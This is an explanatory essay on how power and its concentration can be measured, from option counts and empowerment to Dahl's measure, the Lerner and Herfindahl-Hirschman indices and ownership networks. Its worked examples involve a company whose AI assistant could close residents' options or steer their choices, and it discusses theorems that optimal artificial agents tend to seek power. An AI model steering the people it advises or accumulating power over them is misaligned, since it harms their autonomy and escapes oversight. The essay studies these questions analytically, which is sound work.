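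Economists mostly let the researcher choose what counts as one option. It can be a single act, a bundle of acts or an act together with its results, depending on how much detail the question needs. In Cote's example, a researcher measuring freedom of speech can divide speech into types, such as academic, religious and anti-government speech, and count the types open to each person. Carter's method has no obvious way to do this, because types of speech don't come in equal physical amounts. The economists' approach seems more useful for measuring power over a town, as long as the researcher fixes the list of options before looking at the results.

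### Empowerment

Researchers in artificial life and robotics used information theory to develop a similar measure. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced "empowerment" as a measure of "how much control or influence" an agent has (quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, 2025). They treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it by observing the later state of the world. The more different messages it can reliably transmit, the more influence it has.

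The formula for a sequence of n actions is

E = max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; o)

where a₁ to aₙ are the actions and o is what the agent observes after the last of them. The term I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the observation, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The maximum ranges over every probability distribution that the agent could use to choose its actions, and information theorists call the result the capacity of the channel. As *Empowerment* (2013) points out, the distribution that achieves the maximum need not describe how the agent really behaves. Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do, even if it never does it.

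*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two extreme cases. Empowerment is zero if actions make no difference, and log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably produce any one of N distinguishable states. In the second case, empowerment ranks situations by their number of options, like the rule in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, because log₂ N rises with N.

The two measures differ when options duplicate each other or are unreliable. Ten options that lead to only five distinguishable results have a capacity of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so exact duplicates add nothing, and nobody has to group them first. Unreliability also lowers capacity. Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which does its own job 90% of the time and the other button's job the rest of the time. A count would give her two options, which would be worth one bit if they worked perfectly, but their capacity is only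 0.53 bits.

In the original formula, the agent's whole sequence of actions is fixed in advance. Later versions let the agent watch what happens and adjust, as a person would. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses one of these versions and counts whole paths through time, so that in a predictable world empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable paths. This is similar to Carter's combinations, since both depend on the sequences of actions a person can take, not only on her next action.

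Empowerment still requires somebody to decide which results count as different. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the modeller chooses a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the sensor registers only whether a resident has a job, two jobs with very different wages count as the same result. If it registers the colour of her screen, new colour schemes count as an increase in her power.

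Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment can end up giving her wide influence over things that matter to none of her possible goals, even when it could instead let her attain all of them. Suppose the company closes 7 of a resident's 10 options and offers her 1,000 screen colour schemes in return. She can now combine any of 3 options with any of 1,000 schemes, so her empowerment rises from log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to log₂ 3,000 = 11.55 bits. Alexander Turner's POWER reduces this problem by averaging over the goals an agent might have. Anyone who wants a measure that doesn't depend on goals has to choose the sensor carefully and keep it fixed, or a provider could improve its score by adding trivial choices.

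### Measuring changes in behaviour

The measures so far all look for a change in what B can do. Dahl's measure of degree is just as neutral but needs no closed option. With p₁ for the probability that B acts in a certain way when A intervenes, and p₂ for the probability when A doesn't, the amount of A's power over B is

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl illustrates M with a student called Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1%, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, and M is 0.98. M is 1 when B always does what A wants and would never have done it otherwise, 0 when A's intervention makes no difference, and negative when it makes B less likely to do what A wants. Voting-power indices apply a related idea to committees by measuring how often one member's vote would change the result.

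It is often hard to estimate how likely an outcome would be if the actor did nothing, as it was in the Senate study, but Dahl pointed out that we can sometimes avoid the problem. Suppose a bill passes with probability p₁ if a senator works for it, p₂ if he works against it and p₃ if he does nothing. His power is p₁ − p₃ when he works for a bill and p₃ − p₂ when he works against one. Adding the two cancels p₃ and leaves p₁ − p₂. We can therefore compare what happens when an actor works for an outcome with what happens when it works against it, without observing what happens when it does nothing.

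This is useful for an assistant that is always giving advice. If it randomly recommends different options to similar residents, the difference in their choices shows its influence, even if no one in town remembers life without it. Knowing that residents agree with the assistant 80% of the time would not be enough, because an assistant that accurately predicted what they were already going to do would have the same record.

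Dahl's measure also misses A's ability to prevent something B doesn't intend to do. It deals with one response at a time, and if B never intended to make that response, preventing it leaves p₁ and p₂ both at 0. A company that could stop a resident from moving away would score 0 if she never wanted to move. An option-based measure includes this ability, which may become important if she changes her mind.

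### The withdrawal and steering cases

To apply these measures to the invented cases, we assume that each of a resident's 10 options leads to a different state, and that she takes her best available option unless the assistant influences her.

| What we measure | Withdrawal case | Steering case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a resident's options that the company can close | 0.7 | 0 |
| Her empowerment before and after the company acts | 3.32 bits, then 1.58 | 3.32 bits, unchanged |
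| Largest change the company can make to the probability of a single choice | 1 | 0.8 |

In the withdrawal case, each resident's empowerment could fall from log₂ 10 to log₂ 3, a loss of 1.74 bits. If the company then closed two of the remaining three options, each resident would lose another 1.58 bits. The first step removes seven options and the second removes two, so the first is three and a half times as large by count, but the two are nearly equal in bits. Both scales rank the three situations in the same order, so the choice between them has to rest on a view about how much each lost option matters. People who think the last few options matter most may prefer bits.

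Dahl's measure has an absolute value of 1 in the withdrawal case, because a resident who would certainly have taken the option worth 8 will certainly not take it once the company closes it. It is 0 for the closed options she would never have taken. We can therefore infer from the 1 that the company can change her plans completely, but not how many other plans it could also block.

In the steering case, the company cannot close any options, so the option count is 0. It would still be 0 if the company sent every resident to the option worth 1. A resident would never take that option without advice, but she takes it 80% of the time when the company recommends it, so M is 0.8. For the option worth 6, the result depends on the baseline. Compared with giving no advice, recommending it has no effect, because she would take it anyway. Compared with recommending something else, it raises the probability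 that she takes the option from 0.2 to 1, a difference of 0.8.

Information theory gives a figure above zero here too if we apply it to the company instead of the resident, treating the company's recommendation as the action and the resident's choice as the result. The resident takes the option worth 6 when she ignores the advice, so the company has the most influence when it recommends the other nine options equally often. She follows its recommendation 80% of the time, so the capacity is 0.8 × log₂ 9 = 2.54 bits. The resident keeps all 3.32 bits of her own empowerment, while the company has 2.54 bits of influence over how she uses it. The two figures share a formula but measure different quantities, so a report on the resident's empowerment alone would leave out the company's influence.

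Defenders of the option count can accept its result of 0 as correct. Carter says that advertising and emotional propaganda change what people are inclined to do without making them unfree to do anything else, and he would presumably say the same of the assistant's advice. As with Kramer's locked room, a resident who doesn't realise that she could apply for jobs by herself is still free to do so, but if the company had withheld knowledge she needed in order to apply, the count would rise above 0. Steering can therefore turn into closing options if residents come to depend on the company for the knowledge they would need to act without its help.

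## How do welfare-based measures of power work?

Welfare-based measures assess power by gains and losses in people's welfare, interests or goals. Unlike a count of options, they consider what each option is worth to the person who takes it. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) quotes a definition by Randall Bartlett under which A has power over B if A can change B's decisions, or the welfare B experiences, from what they would have been if A had not existed or acted.

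Welfare can be used to measure power in several ways, and the results differ. Some theorists count what someone gives up to influence a person and what that person loses by refusing. Competition economists look for harm to buyers. Researchers on artificial agents have proposed measuring how well someone could do on average across many possible goals, or how well she could do if another actor worked against her.

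### What it costs to influence someone, and to refuse

Dahl's measure M measures how much A changes the probability of what B does, but not what either of them gives up. Suppose two employers can each get their staff to work on Sundays, which the staff would otherwise never do. The first has to pay each person an extra $300, while the second only has to ask, because there is no other work nearby and the staff are afraid of losing their jobs. M is 1 in both firms, yet most people would say the second employer has more power.

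Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that an adequate measure of power must include both sides' opportunity costs, meaning the value of what they give up. The costs of A's power over B are what A gives up to acquire or use it, and its strength is what B would lose by refusing to do what A wants. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* lists costs and strength separately from the amount of power, which corresponds to Dahl's M.

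If B weighs these losses, she complies whenever refusing would leave her worse off than complying. The strength of A's power therefore also limits what A can demand. In the withdrawal case, the welfare from a resident's best option could fall from 8 to 3 if she refused to hand over her medical records, so the strength of the company's power is 5. She would accept a demand that lowered her welfare by 4 but reject one that lowered it by 6.

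Counting A's own welfare losses helps to distinguish threats from offers, which a behavioural measure treats alike. A has to provide what it promised if an offer works, but need not carry out a threat that works.

The approach works less well for steering. If a resident ignored a recommendation to take the option worth 1, she would take the one worth 6 instead and be 5 better off. On Harsanyi's account, the company's power over her therefore has no strength, even though she follows the advice 80% of the time. She follows it because she lets the assistant weigh the options for her, which a measure of her incentives can't capture.

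Often both sides can put pressure on each other, and for these cases Harsanyi developed a different measure, based on game theory. Rausser and Swinnen credit him with bringing the tools of game theory to the study of social power. The measure draws on bargaining theory, in which each side's share depends on what it would get if the talks failed. Suppose the company and the town council are dividing gains of 100. Without a deal, the company would get 10 and the town 50. In John Nash's solution, if the gains can be divided freely, each side gets its fallback plus half of the remaining 40, so the company gets 30 and the town 70. If the town's older methods of booking and hiring then lapse, its fallback drops to 10. The remainder is now 80 and each side gets 50, so the company gains 20 without making a threat.

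Strength still doesn't show how important the matter is to B. A company that chooses the colour of a clinic's walls has less power over a patient than one that decides whether the clinic treats her. In *Toward a theory of social power*, Goldman (1972) wanted a theory that could help settle questions such as whether a "power elite" dominates a country, which requires giving vital matters more weight than trivial ones. In that paper and in *On the Measurement of Power* (1974), he considered both what is at stake for the people affected and what someone must give up to exert influence.

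One simple way to measure the stake is to subtract B's welfare in the worst outcome A can bring about from B's welfare in the best. This requires a view of what is good for B, which again raises Lukes's question of who decides a person's interests. But it doesn't require knowing what would have happened without A.

### Inferring power from what buyers lose

A regulator rarely knows what each buyer would give up to avoid a seller's terms, so competition economists often start from prices. A firm has market power if it can profitably keep its price above the level that competition would allow. In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner proposed an index of it:

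L = (P − MC) / P

L is the share of the price, P, that exceeds the marginal cost, MC, which is the cost of producing one more unit. L is 0 if competitors undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost, and close to 1 if marginal cost is only a small fraction of the price. For a firm that sets its price to maximize profit, L also equals 1/e, where e is the percentage of sales it would lose by raising its price by 1%. If buyers have no other seller to turn to, e is small and L is large.

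Suppose a medical test costs $2 to provide, and 100 − 10P people buy it at a price of P dollars. Under competition the price is $2 and 80 people buy. A monopolist earns the most by charging $6, at which 40 people buy, and L is (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67. Economists measure the harm to buyers by the fall in consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay. Here it falls from $320 to $80. Of the $240 that buyers lose, $160 becomes the monopolist's profit. The other $80 is the surplus that 40 people would have had from tests they no longer buy, and nobody receives it.

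The Lerner index (L) is hard to interpret for software. A small developer who sells a game for $5 and spends 5 cents to supply each extra copy scores 0.99, even if she has hundreds of rivals and never recovers what she spent on writing the game. A company that charges less than its marginal cost scores below 0, and for a free service the formula divides by zero. L also doesn't measure a monopolist's unused power to raise its price.

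US antitrust law adopted a broader version of the same idea in the late 1970s. Under the consumer welfare standard, which the legal scholar Robert Bork did much to promote, courts ask whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for example through higher prices, lower output or worse quality. In 2017 the legal scholar Lina Khan argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* that courts applying this standard paid too much attention to short-term prices. Amazon had long accepted losses or thin profits to grow, while competing sellers came to depend on its marketplace and delivery network. Its low prices could help it build a position that it might exploit later. The law on predatory pricing offered little protection, because since 1993 the Supreme Court had required proof that a company was pricing below cost and was likely to recover its losses afterwards. Khan thought that courts using this test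 could overlook a company that recovered its losses from other products or from its suppliers.

Defenders of the standard, including the legal scholars Herbert Hovenkamp and Joshua Wright, reply that it has always covered more than price. Courts can also consider quality and innovation, as well as future harm if there is evidence for it. They argue that punishing a company for low prices would hurt buyers now to prevent harm that may never happen, and that "too much control" gives judges no clear test to apply.

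US practice in 2026 lies between these positions. Holding a monopoly is not illegal in itself, and courts still generally work within the consumer welfare standard, but they can find monopoly power even where users pay nothing. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly because Google could change its product without worrying that users would leave. In November 2025 another judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta because he counted TikTok and YouTube as Meta's rivals, and the commission appealed in January 2026. Under Khan, who chaired it from 2021 to 2025, the commission joined the Justice Department in issuing merger guidelines in 2023 that rely heavily on market shares, summarised in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Her successor kept the guidelines in force in 2025.

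The defenders make a strong case about what courts should punish, but a weaker one for measuring power by harm. In the withdrawal case each resident has gained 2, so an economist who looked only for harm to buyers would find none. A council that waited for harm would learn of the company's power only after the company had used it. The judge in the Google case had a better test, asking what the company could do to its users without losing them.

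### Getting what you want without having power

Barry's work on luck raises a general problem for inferring power from outcomes, including prices. He defines luck as the chance of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying adds to that chance. Their sum is the probability that you succeed if you try. A person with luck of 0.9 and decisiveness of 0.05 succeeds 95% of the time when she tries. Someone with luck of 0.1 and decisiveness of 0.6 succeeds only 70% of the time, although trying adds twelve times as much to her chance of success.

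Barry also distinguished power from decisiveness. *Power and Luck* quotes him as saying that an actor has more power "the more opposition he can overcome". Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority. If eight members split four to four, the ninth decides the result, so her decisiveness is 1. If the other eight all agree, her vote changes nothing, so her decisiveness is 0. Her power is the same in both cases because she has the same vote under the same rules. To measure it, we have to consider the various ways the others might vote, including ways they never will.

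Barry's distinction between luck and power also applies to countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but this makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham, 2004) gives the starker example of a slave whose preferences perfectly match his master's. The slave always gets what he wants but may have no power at all. If we measured power by satisfied preferences, he would score as high as his master.

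The residents in the withdrawal case are in a milder version of the slave's position. They are doing well because the company, for now, wants to keep their options open. They do gain 2, but in Barry's terms most of that gain is luck, since they could not keep it if the company changed its mind.

Dowding extended the idea to what he calls systematic luck, in which people's place in society gets them what they want without their having to act. His example is capitalists, who benefit because governments that must win elections cannot risk the short-term costs of moving to socialism. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and LaDawn Haglund object that a benefit this regular is hardly luck. Owners of capital constrain politicians just by carrying on their business, because a government's electoral prospects depend on what those owners do. Income distribution and welfare provision in Scandinavia also suggest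 that how much power capitalists have is partly a political choice, and calling it luck discourages people from asking who made that choice.

A lasting match between one group's interests and what governments do needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that the group has power. Dowding sensibly proposes testing whether capitalists can respond when someone challenges their interests. They will be able to if they are powerful, but not if they are merely lucky. We can't tell which is true from how well they are doing before the challenge.

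In a chapter with Manfred Holler, Braham concludes that a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's own preferences. They are responding to Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén, who analysed a simple vote in which member a needs the support of either b or c. If a can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, b or c will accept almost nothing rather than be left out, so Napel and Widgrén inferred that b and c have virtually no power. The Banzhaf index, which counts how often a member could turn a winning group into a losing one by leaving it, gives a 3/4 and the other two 1/4 each. Braham and Holler defend figures of this kind because b is still able to refuse the offer, even if unwilling to. They compare this to a castaway who dislikes Wagner and never plays his recording of *Parsifal*, but is still able to play it.

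This rule excludes measuring the residents' power by how satisfied they are, but it allows measuring the company's power by what it could do to the residents' welfare, because the preferences in that calculation belong to the residents, not the company. Braham and Holler explicitly leave open what part other people's preferences should play.

### Averaging over possible goals

Instead of asking how well someone does by her own lights, we can ask how well she could do if she had any of a wide range of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues took this approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, published in 2021. They were studying artificial agents that move step by step between states of the world and collect rewards. Their measure for an agent in state s is

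POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a possible goal, which assigns a reward to each state. V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect under that goal from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now, and the fraction in front rescales the total so that a reward of 1 at every future step gives a score of 1. E is the average over possible goals, weighted by a probability distribution that the researcher chooses.

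Suppose a resident picks one of n options and keeps it for good, and the reward for each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Her POWER is then the average reward of the best option, n/(n + 1). If the company closes seven of her 10 options, her POWER falls from 10/11, or about 0.91, to 0.75. It falls even if her favorite option remains, because POWER averages over the goals she could have, and with many of them she would have lost her best option.

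The scores depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Suppose one resident can reach a clinic and a school, while another can reach a job centre, a cinema and a park. With the assumption above, the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.75. Suppose instead that only one place has any value under each goal, and that this place is worth 1. It is the clinic in nine goals out of ten and the job centre in the tenth. The first resident then scores 0.9 and the second 0.1, although each can still reach the same places as before.

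In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) rejects POWER partly for this reason. He cites David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, philosophers who have criticised theorems meant to show that a wide range of goals would lead artificial agents to seek power. As Oberman reads them, the theorems' conclusions depend on the assumed distribution over goals. We can infer little about the goals an agent will actually have from a result about most of the goals on a list, unless agents acquire their goals by something like a random draw from that list. Tarsney accepts that power is useful for many purposes, but he thinks we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantial about its goals.

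The criticism doesn't apply to every comparison. Oberman points out that if everything achievable in one situation is also achievable in a second, the second is at least as powerful, without any assumption about goals. For example, a resident with 10 options is at least as powerful as one with only 3 of those 10. The choice of distribution affects the size of the gap but can't reverse the order. It decides the order only when each situation offers something the other lacks, as in Oberman's example of a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel.

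POWER also includes some of what Barry called luck. With rewards between 0 and 1, a resident with a single option scores 0.5, even though she has no choice. If every reward lay between 0.8 and 1, her single option would score 0.9, almost as much as 10 options did before. Oberman objects that a measure of power should track the ability to change outcomes, not the value of the available outcomes. We could remove the luck by subtracting the average value of a randomly picked option. With rewards between 0 and 1, that leaves 0.41 for 10 options, 0.25 for 3 and 0 for 1. But we would still have to choose the distribution of rewards.

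### What a person can secure whatever the other actor does

Oberman's own measure avoids averaging over goals by asking what a person can guarantee. He is concerned with an AI system that can only give advice, and with a person who follows it part of the time. Her guaranteed value is

W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(x, ε, π, σ)

Here x is her situation and ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. Her plan for when she acts on her own is π, which cannot depend on what the advice says. The advisor's choice of messages is σ, and V is how well things go for her as a result. For each plan, we find the messages that would be worst for her, and then we pick the plan whose worst result is best. If she ignores all advice, ε is 0 and her guaranteed value is what she could achieve alone.

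Taking the minimum in the formula means assuming an advisor who works against her, however unlikely that is. Oberman calls this a normative commitment and bases it on the republican idea, which he credits to Pettit, that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. The measure therefore counts unexercised power, which the Lerner index and other measures of actual results leave out. But it treats a trusted surgeon and a murderer with a knife similarly, since either could kill the patient. Guaranteed value is best read as a measure of how vulnerable someone is, not of how much harm she should expect.

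Oberman defines a person's power as a family of guaranteed values, one for each goal she could have. To get a single number, he uses the goals she started with, which is open to Braham and Holler's objection to using a person's own preferences. A resident who wanted only one of the three options that the company cannot close would lose no guaranteed value, even though the company could close the other seven. Keeping the whole family of values would show the loss, but the measure would then be a long list instead of a single number.

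Oberman measures the advisor's power differently, by how far the advisor could move events from the course they would otherwise take. He expresses this as the largest difference the advisor can make to the probability of any event, including both what the person does and what happens next. For a single choice in the steering case, this is 0.8, the same as Dahl's measure. The result is the same whether the company moves a resident to the option worth 8 or the one worth 1, because the advisor's ability to do damage also counts as power. Oberman thinks using one measure for both the advisor and the person would either credit the advisor with the person's own resourcefulness or miss messages that change nothing today but close off her options.

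### Welfare in the two invented cases

In the town example, we compare each resident's position with her position before the company arrived, when her best option was worth 6. To calculate guaranteed value, we suppose that in the withdrawal case the company closes all 7 options. In the steering case, we suppose that it recommends the option worth 1, which we take to be the worst available. Oberman's model has no actor who can close options, but the same calculation applies.

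| | Withdrawal case | Steering case |
|---|---|---|
| Actual welfare | 8 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 |
| Change from 6 | +2 | +1.6 |
| Guaranteed value | 3 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 |
| Change from 6 | −3 | −4 |
| Best result the company can bring about minus the worst | 5 | 5.6 |

In both cases actual welfare has risen and guaranteed value has fallen. Someone who measures power by actual results will correctly conclude that the company has done the residents good, but may also conclude that it has gained no power over them, which doesn't follow.

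The loss of guaranteed value is larger in the steering case only because of the numbers we chose. If a resident follows the advice a fraction f of the time, her actual welfare rises by 2f and her guaranteed value falls by 5f. At f = 0.6 her guaranteed value would fall by 3, the same as in the withdrawal case, and at lower f it would fall by less.

The figure of 2 also assumes that she can't decide to stop following the advice, because Oberman holds ε fixed when he calculates guaranteed value. If we instead allowed her to ignore every recommendation, she could always take the option worth 6, and her guaranteed loss in the steering case would be 0. Which calculation is right depends on how she would respond to bad advice. If she would notice it and stop listening, she is much less exposed than if she has lost the habit of checking, and we can't tell from the 80% figure alone which is true.

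The withdrawal case is more sensitive to the baseline. Measured from the 3 that a resident would have if the company disappeared tomorrow, her actual welfare is 5 higher and her guaranteed value is unchanged, so the company seems to have put her at no risk. Oberman acknowledges a related limitation in his approach. He always compares people with their original, unassisted selves, although their ability to manage alone may decline with disuse. The last row of the table avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the baseline. It shows that the company can move a resident's welfare by 5 in the withdrawal case and by 5.6 in the steering case.

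## How is power over many people combined into a measure of concentration?

Every resident in the two invented cases is in the same position, so a figure for one resident describes the company's power over the whole town. In a real population, many actors have power over different people, in different matters and to different degrees. To measure how concentrated that power is, we have to calculate how much each actor has and then describe how unevenly they share the total.

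### What to add up

To measure concentration, we first need a list of actors. Suppose one firm handles a town's clinic bookings, another handles its job applications, and the same company owns both. Power will look less concentrated if we count the two firms separately than if we count their parent company as one actor.

We also need a list of the people and bodies subject to the power, and they may not all count equally. Dahl doubted that 49 undergraduates should be treated like 49 senators. Similarly, an actor that can sway nine town councillors may affect residents more than one that can sway 50 residents directly.

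The choice of matters can change the result just as much. If one company controls every route to a job and an unrelated company controls every route to a doctor, each holds all the power in its own matter but only half when the two matters are pooled. A resident looking for work gains nothing from a different company controlling the clinics, so it is safer to report each matter separately before combining them.

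It is harder to decide how to weigh slight power over many people against great power over a few. The company in the withdrawal case could close 7 options for each of 100 residents. A website that could close one option for each of 700 people would have the same total, 700. If we square each person's losses before adding them, the company scores 4,900 and the website 700. If we count only people who could lose more than half of their 10 options, the company scores 100 and the website 0.

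The definition of power doesn't determine which of these sums to use. There is a good case for giving heavy losses extra weight, since someone who loses one option in ten can usually turn to another. But slight influence over each of millions of voters can decide who governs. In that case, it seems better to count the government as another body under the actor's influence than to exaggerate the effect on each voter.

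### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Once each actor has an amount, we can divide it by the total to get the actor's share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one company advises the whole town, H is 1. If two companies advise 50 residents each, H is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and if 100 companies advise one resident each, it is 0.01. The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equal actors that would give the same H. Squaring makes large shares count for more than they would in a simple average. We can calculate H from shares alone, so we can use it for a free service, where we can't use the Lerner index.

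When the US antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers, they express shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000 instead of 1. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, classes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal firms would score 2,000 and six would score 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger will substantially lessen competition, or tend to create a monopoly, if it meets either of two tests:

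- It raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.
- It raises the index by more than 100 and creates a firm with more than 30% of the market.

A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. For example, a firm with 20% of the market that buys one with 5% adds 200 points. The companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the merger exceeds the thresholds. The thresholds of 1,800 and 100 date from 1982. The agencies raised them in 2010 and restored them in 2023, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats the 2023 guidelines as current.

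These thresholds reflect experience with competition between sellers, so we can't infer from them how much concentration of other kinds of power is dangerous. They also apply only after someone has defined the market. In the Meta case, leaving out TikTok and YouTube would have given Meta a larger share.

Shares also leave out the amount of power. Suppose two towns each have two companies, and each company serves 50 residents. For each resident it serves, a company could close one trivial option in the first town and 7 options in the second. H is 0.5 in both towns, so a report on concentration should also give the amount of power.

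### The Gini coefficient

Economists usually measure inequality of income or wealth with the Gini coefficient. For n actors with amounts x₁ to xₙ and an average of m, it is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²m)

G is the average difference between two actors' amounts, including each actor paired with itself, divided by twice the average amount. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one actor out of many has everything.

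Two companies with equal power have a Gini coefficient (G) of 0, although H is 0.5. If we add the 100 residents to the list as actors with no such power, G rises to 0.98 and H doesn't change. G therefore depends heavily on who we think could have held power, while H depends only on those who hold some. H is the better measure of whether power lies with few actors, because G is 0 even when two companies divide a country equally between them.

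If we instead applied the Gini coefficient to the residents' own options, it would measure equality among the residents but not how much power someone else has over them. In the withdrawal case, G would be 0 both before and after the company closed the 7 options, because all the residents would lose equally.

### When shares are not power

Both indices take the amounts as given, but an actor's share of a resource can be a poor measure of its power. Votes are a clear example because the voting rules determine exactly what each share can achieve. The Banzhaf index counts the winning groups that would lose without a given voter. Dividing each voter's count by the total for all voters gives a share of power that we can compare with the voter's share of the votes.

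Suppose three shareholders have 51, 25 and 24 votes, and a motion needs more than half of the 100. H calculated from vote shares is 0.51² + 0.25² + 0.24² = 0.38. But the first shareholder decides every motion alone, and the other two can never change a result. The Banzhaf shares are therefore 1, 0 and 0, and H calculated from them is 1.

Now suppose the votes are 49, 49 and 2. H on shares rises to 0.48, which suggests that this second company is more concentrated than the first. Yet any two shareholders can pass a motion and none can do so alone. Each can change the result equally often, so each has a third of the power. H on power is therefore only 0.33, which makes the second company much less concentrated than the first by voting power.

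H can depend on which index of voting power is used. The index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954 considers every order in which voters could join a group one at a time. A voter's share of power is the fraction of those orders in which their arrival makes the group a winning one. If three shareholders have 50, 25 and 25 votes, the largest needs one of the others to win, and the other two can't win without her. The Banzhaf shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give an H of 0.44. The Shapley-Shubik shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which give an H of 0.50.

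Converting counts into shares also hides how often any voter can change the result. If 101 voters each cast one vote by tossing a coin, a voter changes the result only when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. With 401 voters, the figure is about 4%. Lionel Penrose, who devised the Banzhaf index in 1946, before Banzhaf did, showed that this chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, so quadrupling the number of voters halves each one's chance.

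The calculation assumes that people vote independently. If 51 of the 101 voters always voted as one company advised, the company would decide every result. H calculated from votes would still be 0.01, so we also need to know who influences the voters.

### A supplier behind two companies

A similar problem arises when several companies rely on the same supplier. Suppose two companies each advise 50 of the town's 100 residents, and each could close 7 options for each of its users. H is 0.5 when calculated over the companies alone. This leaves out their shared supplier, which could close the same options for all 100 residents by withdrawing the model that both companies' assistants run on.

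Adding the supplier to the list makes H a worse measure of concentration. Each company could close 350 options and the supplier could close 700, so the total is 1,400 and the shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. H falls to 0.375, even though the added actor could cut off the whole town. This happens because the calculation treats power as a fixed quantity divided among the actors, when the supplier and the companies have power over the same options.

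A better method is to calculate the index separately at each level, which gives 0.5 for the companies and 1 for the supplier. It also helps to report the largest number of people any single actor could cut off, which is 100 here.

H can mislead even when it is calculated separately for each level. If the assistants need both the supplier's model and another firm's data centre, each of these two firms could cut off all 100 residents. Each firm could therefore close half of the combined total of options, which gives the pair an H of 0.5. The two companies that served 50 residents each had the same H, even though each resident depended on only one of them and now depends on two firms, either of which could withdraw.

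Like any provider, the supplier has little power if its customers could replace it overnight, but if switching took six months, it could close the residents' options for that long. Market shares alone can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to ask what would happen if the supplier withdrew.

### Control through chains of ownership

Like suppliers, owners can have power over a company directly or through a chain of other companies. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) traced these chains across the world economy, starting with 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 database. From each one, it followed ownership links down to every company in which it held shares, directly or indirectly, and up to every shareholder. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and people, joined by about a million ownership ties.

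The database recorded only ownership, so Vitali and colleagues had to infer control, and they compared three rules for doing so. The linear rule gives each shareholder the same percentage of control as of shares. The threshold rule gives full control to anyone with more than 50% of the shares and none to the others. The relative rule divides the square of each holding by the sum of the squares of all holdings, so a shareholder with 10% gets 53% of the control if 90 others have 1% each. The three rules and the Banzhaf index divide control within the two sets of shareholders above as follows.

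| Rule | Holdings of 51, 25 and 24 | Holdings of 49, 49 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.51, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
| Threshold | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Relative | 0.68, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| Banzhaf | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Whichever rule they used, the next step was the same. Let Cᵢⱼ be the control that actor i has over company j, and vⱼ the company's operating revenue. The total value under i's control is

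cᵢ = sum over j of Cᵢⱼ × (vⱼ + cⱼ)

An actor therefore controls part or all of a company's revenue and of whatever that company controls. Suppose an investor owns 60% of a firm that owns 60% of a second firm, and each firm has revenue of 100. The investor controls 60 + 36 = 96 under the linear rule and 200 under the threshold rule.

When companies own shares in each other, the formula counts the same value again each time control passes round the circle. It could even attribute the whole group's revenue to someone with a tiny stake in one member. Vitali and colleagues developed an algorithm to correct this, but their total still counts a company's revenue once for every actor above it in a simple chain, just as our supplier calculation counted the same options twice. The results below are shares of that total, not of the world's revenue.

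They found that 737 shareholders, or 0.61% of the total, held 80% of the control. By comparison, the top 4.35% accounted for 80% of operating revenue. Nearly 40% of the control belonged to a tightly linked core of 147 companies, which mostly owned one another. Three quarters of the core companies were financial firms. Overall concentration was similar under all three rules, although the table shows how much their results can differ for a single company.

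Revenue was a poor guide to this kind of control. Walmart was among the largest companies by revenue, but its network control was zero because it held no shares in other transnational companies. That figure is correct for control of companies through ownership, but it does not mean that Walmart had no power over its suppliers or staff.

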